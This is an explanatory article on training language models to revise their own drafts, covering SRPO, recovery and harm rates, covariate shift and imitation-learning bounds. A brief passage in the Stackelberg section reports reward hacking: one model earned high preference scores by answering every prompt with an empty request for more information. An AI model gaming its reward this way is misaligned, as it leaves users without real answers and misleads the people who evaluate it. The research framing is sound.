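# Do models trained to revise fixed drafts fail on their own drafts?

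## What a self-revision policy is and where its drafts come from

A self-revision policy, or reviser, is a language model that receives a prompt and a draft response and writes a new response to improve on the draft. It can be a whole model or one mode of a model that also does other things. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives every possible action a probability; for a language model, the actions are pieces of text. Developers often train a reviser on drafts they collected in advance. In use, it has to improve drafts it has just written, and it may not do this well even if it learned to improve the collected drafts.

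In *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B, a fairly small language model, on 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In each pair, a human rater had marked the better summary. From these pairs the model learned, among other things, to produce a better summary when given a worse one. Then, for each post in a test set, it wrote its own summary, revised it, and kept revising the result for up to five rounds.

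LLaMA-7B wrote none of the summaries in those pairs, which were collected years before it existed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes where the summaries came from: the Reddit posters themselves, a model trained to imitate them, the model then being trained on human judgments, and various baselines. These sources make different mistakes. For example, one post is by a nervous 20-year-old about to go on a first date at the beach. The imitating model's summary omits that it is a first date. The model trained on human judgments includes this, and adds that the couple will cycle there. A reviser trained on such pairs learns to repair the omissions of these particular sources.

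A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with the better one marked. The behaviour policy, written μ, is whatever produced the responses in a dataset. It can be a person, a model, or a mixture, as in the Reddit data. Data are on-policy if the model being trained produced them and off-policy if anything else did, including an earlier copy of the same model. Usage varies, though. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "off-policy" only for text that the model wrote before its training began, and calls text from a stored dataset "offline".

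### How drafts at use differ from drafts in training

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use are distributed differently from those in training, but the right response to each input stays the same. For example, a summary that omits the first date needs the same repair whoever wrote it, but the reviser receives such summaries more or less often when it revises its own drafts.

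*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) has a compact statement of the risk. Suppose a learner's error is at most ε on the contexts in its training data. On contexts that it produces itself, its error is then at most

ε + TV(own contexts, training contexts),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This is only a ceiling. It leaves room for a reviser to do badly on unfamiliar drafts, and it is just as compatible with a reviser that copes perfectly well. Which of these happens is a matter for experiment.

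The drafts a model revises can differ from its training drafts in three ways, each with a different remedy. The simplest is a change of author, as with the Reddit summaries, where someone other than the model wrote the training drafts, with different habits and errors.

Training drafts written by the model itself match its own drafts only for a while, because training changes the model. If a team samples drafts from a model, trains the model to correct them, and deploys the result, the deployed model will write slightly different first drafts from the ones it learned to correct. Stiennon and colleagues drew some of their summaries from what they call the current policy, but that policy changes with the next update.

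The usual brake on this drift is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a fixed reference model. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues use, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where r is a learned score for quality, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the charge. A response that the trained model gives twice the probability it had at the start costs about 0.69β. The average of the log ratio over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the name. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty for two reasons: to keep the model from settling on a single kind of answer, and to keep its outputs close to those on which the quality score had been trained. For a reviser it has a further use, since first attempts that stay near the old ones also stay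 near the drafts in the training set. The price is that a penalty strong enough to stop the drift would stop the first attempts from improving as well.

From the second round of revision on, the draft is itself a revision. Its most obvious faults may be gone, leaving whatever the reviser overlooked or introduced. The formal setup of Choi and colleagues draws the two summaries in a pair independently from μ, so neither is a revision of the other. Training therefore includes nothing that corresponds to round two. By contrast, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained a separate corrector for another model's output, and kept adding the corrector's own outputs to the pool from which they drew worse-and-better pairs. Some of the drafts the corrector practiced on could therefore be revisions.

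The Reddit summariser was trained to revise drafts that other authors wrote, the same training changed how it writes first attempts, and it runs for five rounds. We can't tell from the final score alone which of these differences mattered.

### What counts as failure

Papers say that revision "fails" when describing very different results. One such result is that wrong drafts stay wrong, and even this can happen in different ways. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science problems, 56.1% of the wrong answers that five models failed to correct were repeats of the original answer, and 28.1% were new wrong answers. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) reports separate rates for the two cases, one for neglect and one for trying but failing. The split is useful because a model that repeats its answer probably needs help finding errors, while one that gives a new wrong answer needs help with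 the problem itself.

Revision can also make correct drafts wrong. In the MatSciBench runs, it made 342 answers worse and 233 better. The main cause, in 69.6% of the answers it made worse, was a critique of a nonexistent error.

A reviser may also edit nothing. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) call the learned form of this behaviour collapse: training teaches the model to write the best first attempt it can and then leave it almost unchanged. This overlaps with the failure to fix wrong drafts, but it also preserves every correct draft, so the model's reported accuracy can look quite respectable.

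*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports two runs on the same 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, because the procedure kept the original answer in nearly every case. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, a small net change that came from correcting 27 wrong answers and making 31 right answers wrong.

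### The standard measures

Kumar and colleagues report five numbers: accuracy at the first attempt, accuracy at the second, the difference between them, the share of all problems that went from wrong to right, and the share that went from right to wrong. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems, before any training in revision, the first attempt was right 52.6% of the time. Revision corrected 4.6 points' worth of problems and spoiled 15.8:

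52.6 + 4.6 − 15.8 = 41.4.

Asking this model to check its work thus cost it 11.2 points. The full count fits in a small table.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 184 (36.8%) | 79 (15.8%) | 263 (52.6%) |
| Wrong at first | 23 (4.6%) | 214 (42.8%) | 237 (47.4%) |
| Total | 207 (41.4%) | 293 (58.6%) | 500 (100%) |

Shares of all problems depend on both how well the model revises and how many drafts were right or wrong to begin with. Dividing by the row totals separates the two. The recovery rate is the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right, here 23/237, or 9.7%. The harm rate is the share of right drafts that revision makes wrong, here 79/263, or 30.0%. The denominators are easy to confuse. In their running text, Kumar and colleagues give the repairs as a share of wrong answers (9.5%, slightly below the table's figure), but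 then give 15.8% as the proportion of correct answers changed, when it is the share of all problems where a right draft became wrong.

With first-attempt accuracy a, recovery rate r and harm rate h, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)r − ah.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses this identity to show that revision raises accuracy only when the recovery rate r exceeds the harm rate h multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy of the drafts. The multiplier grows with accuracy because a more accurate model has fewer wrong drafts to fix and more correct ones to spoil. It is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5%, means that revision lowers accuracy even if the model fixes every wrong draft.

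Δ can therefore change after training even if the model revises just as well as before. Suppose a model recovers 30% of its wrong drafts and spoils 10% of its right ones. If half its first attempts are right, revision adds 10 points. If training then raises first-attempt accuracy to 80% and leaves both rates unchanged, revision subtracts 2 points. Someone looking only at Δ would conclude that training had damaged the model's ability to revise. Comparing the two rates is safer, but they also depend on which drafts are wrong. The problems that a better model still gets wrong are likely to be harder, and its recovery rate may drop for that reason alone.

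A large net gain can also hide a high harm rate. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on the arithmetic problems by correcting 381 answers and spoiling 44. But only 230 of its answers were right before revision, so its harm rate was 19.1%. Papers use other names for these quantities. Reitich uses "correction" for the recovery rate and "corruption" for the harm rate, while *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses "critique score" for the recovery rate and "confidence level" for one minus the harm rate.

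All of these measures depend on a program that finds the final answer in the model's text. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) tested the same models on the same tasks with two sets of prompts, and revision appeared to hurt with one set and help with the other. The first set tended to cut responses short, so revisions often lacked an answer the program could read and were scored as wrong. With the repaired prompts, mostly the first attempts lacked a readable answer, and supplying one in the revision counted as an improvement. Answer format accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two results. Llama's first score of 17.4% in Zhang's tests is very low for that model, and some of its large gain may also come from format.

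Summaries have no answer key. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model-written summary with one written by a person, and reported how often the model's summary won. Like Δ, the change in this win rate from round to round is a net figure, so the rate can rise even when revision makes some drafts worse.

### Revision with and without outside feedback

A reviser sometimes gets information that neither the prompt nor the draft contains, such as an error message, a failing test, a search result or a person's comment. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls revision without such information intrinsic self-correction. In its test on a sample of 200 arithmetic problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at the first attempt. Revision raised the score to 97.5% when the experimenters used the answer key to stop the model from revising answers that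 were already right. Without the key, revision lowered the score to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

The answer key set the harm rate to zero here. Reitich works out how many corrections each score allows. With the key, the rise from 191 right answers to 195 must mean that GPT-4 corrected exactly four of the nine wrong drafts. Without it, the fall from 191 to 183 could mean anything from no corrections and eight spoiled answers to nine corrections and seventeen spoiled answers. GPT-4 may have been just as good at repairing errors in both conditions.

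Real feedback usually tells a model less than an answer key would. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) showed four models the runtime errors and failed test cases from their attempts at 32 programming problems, and all four beat their single-attempt scores. However, the problems were ones that models had most often failed, and each round of feedback also gave the model another try, so some of the gain might have come without any feedback. On *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under constraints, models received a detailed account of each constraint they had broken. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected 65.36% of its violations, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57%.

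Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the earlier literature and found that revision worked where reliable outside feedback was available. They found no sound evidence that prompting alone could make it work on general tasks, though large-scale fine-tuning could. Their conclusion about prompting now looks too sweeping, because revision by prompting lowered accuracy in only 10 of Zhang's 28 model settings on arithmetic, although it did so in 20 of 28 on yes-or-no reading questions.

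*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) also argues that intrinsic revision cannot work in principle, because a model writes its draft from the prompt and the draft therefore adds no information about the right answer. The study gave models and human annotators the same two passes over the same questions. On a four-choice mathematics test, the humans' average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while GPT-4o's fell from 80.1% to 78.7% and DeepSeek-R1's barely changed. The human result counts against the argument in its strict form, since the annotators improved without receiving any new information either. A second look can evidently find something in a question that the first look missed, so training a model to take a better second look is at least a coherent aim.

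### Why the question matters for alignment

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, use revision in two places. The first is when a model is in use. *Command A* (2025), the report on a commercial model from Cohere, describes training with the method of Choi and colleagues and says this method allows a model to revise its own answers repeatedly. If the model revises its own drafts less well than the ones it trained on, users get the worse revisions and normally never see the drafts.

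The other place is the production of training data. The historical example is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. One prompt was a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then instructed the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it replied that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Next they instructed it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advised against breaking in. They ran this cycle four times on each of 182,831 prompts, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. They then trained a fresh model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary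 helpful answers.

Here the reviser was prompted to revise its own drafts from the start, with no special training in revision. The first revision removed most of the harm, and later ones made less visible improvements. Over the four rounds, harmlessness scores rose and helpfulness scores fell, so a revision can improve one quality of a draft while damaging another. The new model learned to imitate the revisions directly, including whatever the reviser had missed or made worse.

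## Learning to revise from stored preference pairs

Constitutional AI relied on prompting for revision, whereas Choi and colleagues use stored preference pairs to train a model to revise. They claim that the solution to their method, Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO), does not depend on who wrote the stored responses. If this held in practice, a model that learned from drafts written by others would revise its own equally well.

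The more obvious way to train a reviser is to have the model imitate corrected versions of poor drafts. Choi and colleagues argue against this because the model can learn to write the correction from the prompt alone, without using the draft, and because such data are expensive to make. Preference pairs already exist in large numbers.

### A game between a writer and a reviser

SRPO has two policies. The generator, π, writes a draft y for a prompt x. The reviser, π†, receives both and writes a new response y′. Let p(y′ ≻ y | x) be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y′ to y. The two policies then play a game over one quantity:

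min over π, max over π† of E[ p(y′ ≻ y | x) − β KL(π† ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

The reviser is trained to maximise this quantity by writing responses that raters prefer to the draft, while the generator is trained to minimise it by writing drafts that are hard to improve on. Both have a KL penalty weighted by β. The generator's penalty has a plus sign because the generator is minimising.

In this objective, the generator produces the draft y, so the reviser works on the system's own drafts, as it would in use. Choi and colleagues use the stored responses only later, when they turn the game into a loss they can compute.

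To solve the game, fix a draft and ask for the best reviser. The answer has a closed form:

π†(y′ | y, x) = π_ref(y′ | y, x) · exp[ p(y′ ≻ y | x) / β ] / Z(y, x),

where Z(y, x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The reviser thus starts from what the reference model would have written when shown the draft, and gives more weight to responses that raters prefer to it. Suppose that 90% of raters prefer one possible revision to the draft and 60% prefer another, and that the reference model finds them equally likely. With β = 1, the better one becomes only 1.35 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, it becomes 20 times as likely.

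Z also measures how easy a draft is to improve, because it is large when the reference model often produces responses that raters prefer to the draft. With the best reviser in place, the generator's best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) / Z(y, x),

which favours drafts that are hard to improve. Since any response ties with itself, p(y ≻ y | x) = 1/2, and 1/Z is proportional to π†(y | y, x) / π_ref(y | y, x). A good draft in this sense is one that the best reviser is unusually likely to return unchanged. Someone who counted only how often revisions alter the draft might mistake a well-trained SRPO model for a case of the behaviour collapse that Kumar and colleagues describe.

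### From the solution to a training loss

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Comparing two responses removes it. Write ℓ†(y′|y) for the log of π†(y′|y, x) / π_ref(y′|y, x), and ℓ(y) for the log of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). The two closed forms then give

p(y′ ≻ y)/β = ℓ†(y′|y) − ℓ(y) − c,

where c is the same for all responses to the prompt. Exchanging the two responses gives p(y ≻ y′)/β = ℓ†(y|y′) − ℓ(y′) − c. Subtract the second equation from the first, use the fact that the two preferences sum to one, and the result is

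p(y′ ≻ y) = 1/2 + (β/2) [ ℓ†(y′|y) − ℓ†(y|y′) + ℓ(y′) − ℓ(y) ].

In the paper, this identity and the expected loss built on it have their last two terms swapped, as ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′). This matters because, with the best reviser, the printed version would give a generator proportional to π_ref · Z, which favours the drafts that are easiest to improve. But the loss for actual data has the correct signs, and the published algorithm uses that loss, so the error probably didn't affect the experiments.

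For a stored pair with a winner w and a loser l, that loss is

( β[ ℓ†(w|l) − ℓ†(l|w) + ℓ(w) − ℓ(l) ] − 1 )².

A second loss trains only the reviser:

( 1/2 − β[ ℓ†(w|l) − ℓ†(l|l) ] )² + ( 1/2 − β[ ℓ†(w|w) − ℓ†(l|w) ] )².

The first half of SRPO's training objective teaches the reviser to produce the winner when the draft is the loser, and the second half teaches it to keep the draft when the draft is the winner. SRPO therefore trains for both a high recovery rate and a low harm rate, but only on stored responses, since the model writes nothing during training.

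The full loss gives weight 1 − α to the joint loss and α to the reviser's. At α = 1 the generator drops out of the loss, and first drafts change only as a side effect of training the reviser. At α = 0 there are too few equations to determine a unique solution. With three possible responses, for example, the three pairs give three equations for eight free probabilities, and a generator identical to the reference model can satisfy all three. Choi and colleagues varied α in the summary experiments. The reviser's loss alone came close to the best results, the joint loss alone fell short, and mixing them helped somewhat, mainly on unfamiliar texts.

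A single language model writes both first drafts and revisions, depending on the prompt. For a first draft, the prompt contains a Reddit post and an instruction to write a precise and concise summary. For a revision, it contains the same instruction and the draft, labelled as an example summary. It doesn't include an instruction to improve the example, so the model has to learn from the preference pairs how to use it.

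### Does it matter who wrote the stored drafts?

The argument for independence is that the best revision of a draft depends only on the draft itself, not on how common it is or where it came from. Training can therefore use drafts from the behaviour policy μ instead of the generator's without changing the exact solution.

SRPO does have an advantage here over Choi and colleagues' two baselines, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Both also train a generator directly from preference pairs, without a separate model of quality, but the exact solution of each contains an average over μ. IPO, for example, raises the probability of responses that beat the typical response in the dataset, so adding many copies of one weak response can change which response it favours.

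A reviser is independent of μ only if μ can produce every draft, there are unlimited comparisons, and the model can fit all of them exactly. Real datasets fall far short of these conditions. If μ cannot produce a draft, no term of the loss contains it, and the reviser's response to it depends entirely on how the network generalises from other drafts. Among the drafts that do appear, the loss weights each pair by how often μ produces it. A model that cannot fit everything will best fit the drafts that are common in the dataset, which may not be common in its own writing.

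The theory also uses the share of raters who prefer y′, but a stored pair usually has a single verdict, which counts as 100% or 0%. In the summary experiments, where β was 0.01, the correct gap between ℓ†(w|l) and ℓ†(l|l) would be 10 if 60% of raters preferred the winner, but a single verdict sets the target at 50. These errors would average out over many ratings of the same pair. With one rating per pair, the network can average only across pairs that it treats as similar, and which pairs those are again depends on the dataset.

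So the theorem removes one source of dependence on μ, but not the practical ones. It gives no guarantee about covariate shift in a trained network.

### A perfect reviser can stop improving

Choi and colleagues illustrate the claim with three possible responses, A, B and C, and no prompt. C is the best response, since raters prefer it to A 70% of the time and to B 75% of the time. They prefer A to B 99% of the time. Choi and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs from a uniform μ, and another 10,000 from a μ that picked B 70% of the time and each of the others 15%. All three methods favoured C when trained on the uniform data. On the skewed data, DPO and IPO favoured A because it was compared so often with B, while SRPO still favoured C.

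IPO's formula shows how this happens. At β = 1, it gives A 36.2% and C 38.2% under uniform data, but A 39.2% and C 35.2% under skewed data. The skewed dataset still has good coverage, however, since even the rarest comparison between different responses, A against C, would appear about 450 times. The runs also used α = 0, where the loss does not determine the answer, so SRPO's result depends partly on where the optimiser started.

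The paper does not address what happens when an exactly optimal reviser keeps revising, and the example is more useful for that question. The reviser's probabilities follow from the closed form. The reference model in the example chooses uniformly, whatever the draft.

| Draft | Revision at β = 1: A | B | C | Revision at β = 0.1: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35.3% | 21.6% | 43.1% | 11.9% | 0.1% | 88.0% |
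| B | 41.7% | 25.5% | 32.8% | 91.1% | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| C | 31.5% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 82.1% |

At β = 0.1 the reviser is good at repairing A and B, although it usually turns B into A first and needs another round to reach C. It also spoils C about 18% of the time. Feeding each revision back in as the next draft gives these chances of holding the best response:

| First draft from | β | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
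|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 1 | 33.3% | 38.1% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| SRPO's best generator | 1 | 38.8% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Uniform choice | 0.1 | 33.3% | 59.5% | 82.5% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| SRPO's best generator | 0.1 | 86.7% | 82.3% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 79.1% |

This reviser has no training error and has never received an unfamiliar draft, yet it levels off at 39% or 79%. Starting from random drafts at β = 0.1, it peaks at round two and then gets slightly worse. Starting from its own optimal generator, it gets worse at the first revision. It levels off where repairs and damage balance, and the KL penalty keeps the damage from reaching zero. A curve that flattens, or rises and then falls, therefore does not prove covariate shift.

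The limit depends on the details of the example. If the reference model almost always copied its draft instead of choosing at random, the limit at β = 0.1 would be about 97%, though the process would need many more rounds to reach it. At β = 0.01 with the uniform reference, the process would end on C almost every time. These values of β do not carry over to a language model, which spreads its reference probability over an enormous number of responses. The calculation shows that a perfect reviser can saturate, but it does not give the level at which a real one will.

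### SRPO on the model's own drafts

In the summarization experiments, LLaMA-7B first learned to imitate 116,000 human-written examples, then trained on the preference pairs for five passes. The tests used 1,024 Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and 1,024 news articles from XSum, which has one-sentence reference summaries.

SRPO's win rate against the human summaries peaked at round four on Reddit posts. On news articles, it peaked at 90% after five rounds, 15 points above DPO. The news result is more relevant to how the model handles its own drafts, because neither the articles nor the model's summaries of them closely resembled the training data. At the least, the model did not fail badly when revising its own drafts. The difference between four and five rounds probably means little, because with 1,024 prompts, a win rate near 80% has a standard error of 1.25 points.

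The DPO and IPO models had trained only as generators. Choi and colleagues gave these models their own drafts in the prompt and had them revise, but the models gained nothing from revision. This comparison isolates the value of training to revise. It provides no evidence about the difference between stored drafts and a model's own drafts, because these models had never trained on either.

Some of the baseline outputs in the paper's appendix look odd. For an article about a council that cleared personal items from graves, both DPO and IPO summarized an unrelated court case about speeding points and kept that summary through all five revisions. Either the table has a mix-up or the baselines performed poorly on news. In the same example, SRPO added one clause at the first revision and left the summary unchanged in every later round.

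Choi and colleagues also tried SRPO on harder, longer tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 64,000 pairs of chatbot answers and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions. GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model. SRPO's win rate peaked at 56% after one revision and dropped markedly with further revisions. Perhaps the drafts in the second round were too unlike the chatbot answers in the training set. But the three-response example produces the same rise and fall without any such mismatch, so the win rates are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

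On Arena-Hard, SRPO's first drafts beat DPO's 53.7% of the time, and its first revisions beat DPO's first revisions 67.5% of the time. Its win rate against IPO rose less, from 51.1% to 57.5%. Some of these increases may come from DPO and IPO making their answers worse when they revised, so they may overstate how much SRPO's own answers improved.

None of these tests compares the trained model's revisions of stored drafts with its revisions of its own drafts of equal quality. That comparison would have been easy to run, since the Reddit dataset includes summaries by several authors for the same post. Without it, a gain on the model's own drafts shows that some of the skill transfers, but not how much is lost, if any. No people judged the revisions. A summary of 20 to 40 words is also short enough to rewrite from scratch, so the task barely tests whether the model can find one error in a long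 text and leave the rest alone.

### Do revisions win by being longer?

A judge biased toward longer answers would reward a reviser that only adds material. Choi and colleagues don't report average lengths for their summaries, but the appendix has three examples, each with a first draft and a first revision by SRPO.

| Text | Human summary | SRPO's first draft | SRPO's first revision |
|---|---|---|---|
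| Reddit post on caffeine | 20 words | 35 words | 39 words |
| News article on the Irish border | 21 words | 44 words | 40 words |
| News article on graves | 19 words | 20 words | 36 words |

Revision lengthened two of the three drafts and shortened the other, but all three revisions are about twice as long as the human summaries. In the caffeine example, the extra words add useful detail, replacing "a vitamin with caffeine" with the product's name and giving its monthly price. But a 36-word summary can cover more of an article than the 19-word reference, so length alone may explain part of the 90% win rate on news.

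Response length also affects training. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so long responses can produce much larger differences than short ones. In the Arena-Hard experiments, Choi and colleagues used the average log-probability per token instead. This makes the training loss less sensitive to length but does not change any bias the judge may have toward longer answers.

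### SRPO in a commercial model

Cohere, where Choi and colleagues did this work, used SRPO at two stages in training its 111-billion-parameter commercial model. *Command A* reports that the company tried SRPO, DPO, IPO and one older method for teaching the model to follow instructions. The company found SRPO the best across its evaluations and built on the version trained with it, but the paper gives no figures for the comparison.

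The stored drafts were probably closer to the model's own drafts than the Reddit summaries were to LLaMA's. Annotators rated pairs of machine-written answers and often rewrote the better one. Cohere also experimented with repeatedly having the newest checkpoints write answers, scoring them with a reward model, and retraining on the result. These data still become outdated with each update, but they contain recent errors from the same model family.

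Cohere used SRPO again in the last stage of training, which it calls polishing. It alternated SRPO with reinforcement learning on freshly written answers, and found that each phase usually recovered quality lost in the one before. In blind comparisons on general prompts, human annotators preferred the model to GPT-4o 43.2% of the time before polishing and 50.4% after. On code, the rate rose from 30.0% to 46.8%.

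SRPO's share of that gain is unknown because polishing also included the reinforcement learning and a round of imitating the best of four candidate answers. The comparison is also between two versions of the model, not between drafts and their revisions. Cohere's report repeats the claim of independence from the data source, but its win rates provide no evidence about that claim or about repeated self-revision.

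### Separate correctors

Because SRPO uses one model to both draft and revise, training the reviser also changes the drafts. *Aligner* (2024), an earlier method, avoids this by training a separate, small model to revise and leaving the writer unchanged. The small model learns from triples of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer, and then rewrites the other model's output.

*Aligner* claims that a corrector trained once can revise the drafts of any model. This amounts to a claim about covariate shift, because each new model's drafts contain a different mix of errors. The task is easier than self-revision in that the writer does not change while the corrector learns, but harder in that the writer may be far stronger than the models that supplied the training drafts. Running the corrector a second time would also give it its own output to correct, the same problem that arises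 in a second round of self-revision.

*Stream Aligner* (2025) uses a corrector that handles one sentence at a time. The corrector copies the latest sentence if it is good and rewrites it otherwise, and the result is added to the text so far. Each training pair consists of an original and a corrected sentence that follow the same opening. In use, the opening consists of sentences the corrector has already copied or rewritten, so even in a single pass it works from its own earlier output. A bad rewrite near the start becomes part of the context for every later sentence.

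### The same game with fresh drafts

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), from ETH Zürich, uses almost the same game as SRPO but trains without a stored set of drafts. It calls the generator the Leader and the reviser the Follower. If the two KL penalties have equal weight, its objective is SRPO's with the sign reversed, and the best reviser has the same closed form. At each training step, the current model writes a draft and revises it in a second turn, and a preference model compares the draft with the revision. The reviser therefore always trains on the current model's own drafts.

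They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The trained reviser's output was preferred to the model's own draft 60.5% of the time. When the untrained model was asked to revise its own drafts, its revisions were preferred 54.9% of the time. The rates for two other trained models that had not learned to revise were 49.3% and 40.3%. As with SRPO, ordinary preference training did not produce a reviser.

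The preference model that judged this experiment had also provided the training signal, so its results call for caution. In one run, a larger model reached an 85% preference over its starting point by answering every prompt with a short, empty request for more information, because the preference model happened to reward brevity and simplicity.

A separate run with an 8-billion-parameter model used an outside benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, which can correct for the judge's bias towards length. The win rate rose from 35.0% for first drafts to 44.6% for revisions with that correction, and from 25.6% to 34.5% without it. The gain is about the same either way, so length does not explain it. However, on IFEval, a test with instructions that a program can check, accuracy fell from 71.7% for first drafts to 61.9% for revisions. The model's revisions had shown a similar drop before this training, which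 evidently did not fix the problem.

Pásztor and colleagues also had the small reviser work on other models' drafts. The table below combines two of their tables to make a comparison that they do not make themselves. In each row, the opponent is another model's answer. The reviser worked on its own draft in the middle column and on the opponent's answer in the last column.

| Opponent | Wins after revising its own draft | Wins after revising the opponent's answer |
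|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Model trained on an average reward (RLOO) | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Model trained by play against itself and its starting point (Nash-MD-PG) | 59.4% | 60.0% |

The two columns hardly differ, although the drafts varied widely in quality. The reviser may be able to bring any draft up to the same standard, but a simpler explanation is that it mostly ignores the draft and writes a new answer. This is consistent with SRPO's closed form, in which the best revision is the same response for nearly every draft if raters' preferences follow a single scale of quality and β is small. Unfamiliar drafts would cause such a reviser few problems, but only because it had not learned to correct drafts.

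Results under different training weights for the two roles give the simpler explanation some support. Pásztor and colleagues gave the revising role five times the weight of the drafting role. When they weighted the roles equally, first drafts beat the untrained model 76.1% of the time and revisions 78.4%. At five to one, first drafts fell to 72.3% and revisions rose to 80.6%. Most of the apparent gain from revision appeared when weight moved from drafting to revising. Giving the reviser a draft written for a different prompt would show how much it uses the draft.

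## What error bounds say about revising one's own work

The reviser that Pásztor and colleagues trained did equally well on its own drafts and on other models' answers, perhaps because it mostly ignored them. A reviser that does use drafts could do much worse on unfamiliar ones, and SRPO's theory puts no limit on how much worse. Research on imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert, provides such limits for a similar problem. For example, a car that has learned to steer from recordings of an expert can make a small error and end up on a part of the road that the recordings never show.

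### Revision as imitation learning

In imitation learning, a policy observes a state and takes an action, which helps determine the next state. This repeats for T steps, where T is the horizon. For revision, the state is the prompt plus the current draft, the action is the new response, and T is the number of rounds. The next state is the same prompt with the new response as its draft.

Imitation learning theory fits revision only loosely. It assumes that the data show what an expert did in each state, but the winner of a preference pair need not be a good revision of the loser. The classical theorems also count how often the learner's action differs from the expert's, although a draft can have many good revisions. And they add up the loss over all T steps, but only the last draft's quality matters to a user who sees no other drafts.

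The classical theorems also assume that the learner starts where the expert started, for example at the starting line of a race track. A reviser starts from a draft, and in use the model has written that draft itself. The theorems therefore leave out the mismatch between fixed drafts and the model's own drafts, which exists before the reviser makes any edits.

### One round

The bounds for a single round need no expert. Let L be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly a reviser does on a given draft, such as the probability that its revision is wrong. Let P be the distribution of the fixed drafts, together with their prompts, and Q the distribution of the model's own. The difference in average error is

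E_Q[L] − E_P[L] = Σ (Q − P) · L,

where the sum runs over all drafts. It is largest if the reviser always fails on drafts that are more common in use (L = 1) and never fails on the rest (L = 0). What remains is the sum of Q − P over the drafts that are more common in use, which is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q). That is why the ceiling in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* is the training error plus this distance.

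Another bound uses the ratio of the two probabilities. If no draft is more than C times as common in use as in training, then

error on own drafts ≤ C × error on fixed drafts.

Suppose a reviser of mathematical proofs fails on every draft that contains a circular argument and succeeds on all others. Such drafts make up 1% of the training set but 20% of the model's own drafts, and the relative frequencies of the other drafts are the same in both. A test on held-out training drafts would show a 1% error rate, but the error rate on the model's own drafts would be 20%. The total variation distance is 0.19 and the largest ratio is 20, so both bounds give exactly 20%.

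If the reviser also fails on 5% of the other drafts, its error rises from about 6% on fixed drafts to 24% on its own. The first bound gives 25%, but the ratio bound gives 119%, which is useless. The ratio bound is better when the error on fixed drafts is very small. If a reviser makes no errors on the training distribution and C is finite, the ratio bound guarantees that it makes none on its own drafts, while the first bound still allows a 19% error rate.

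For real text, both bounds are usually very loose. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared the answers of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a much smaller model trained to imitate it on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Based on the lengths of the answers alone, the total variation distance was at least 30%, but the models' accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. The study compared answers, not revisions, but by the same arithmetic, the bound for a reviser trained on the large model's answers and used on the small model's would allow at least 30 points of extra error.

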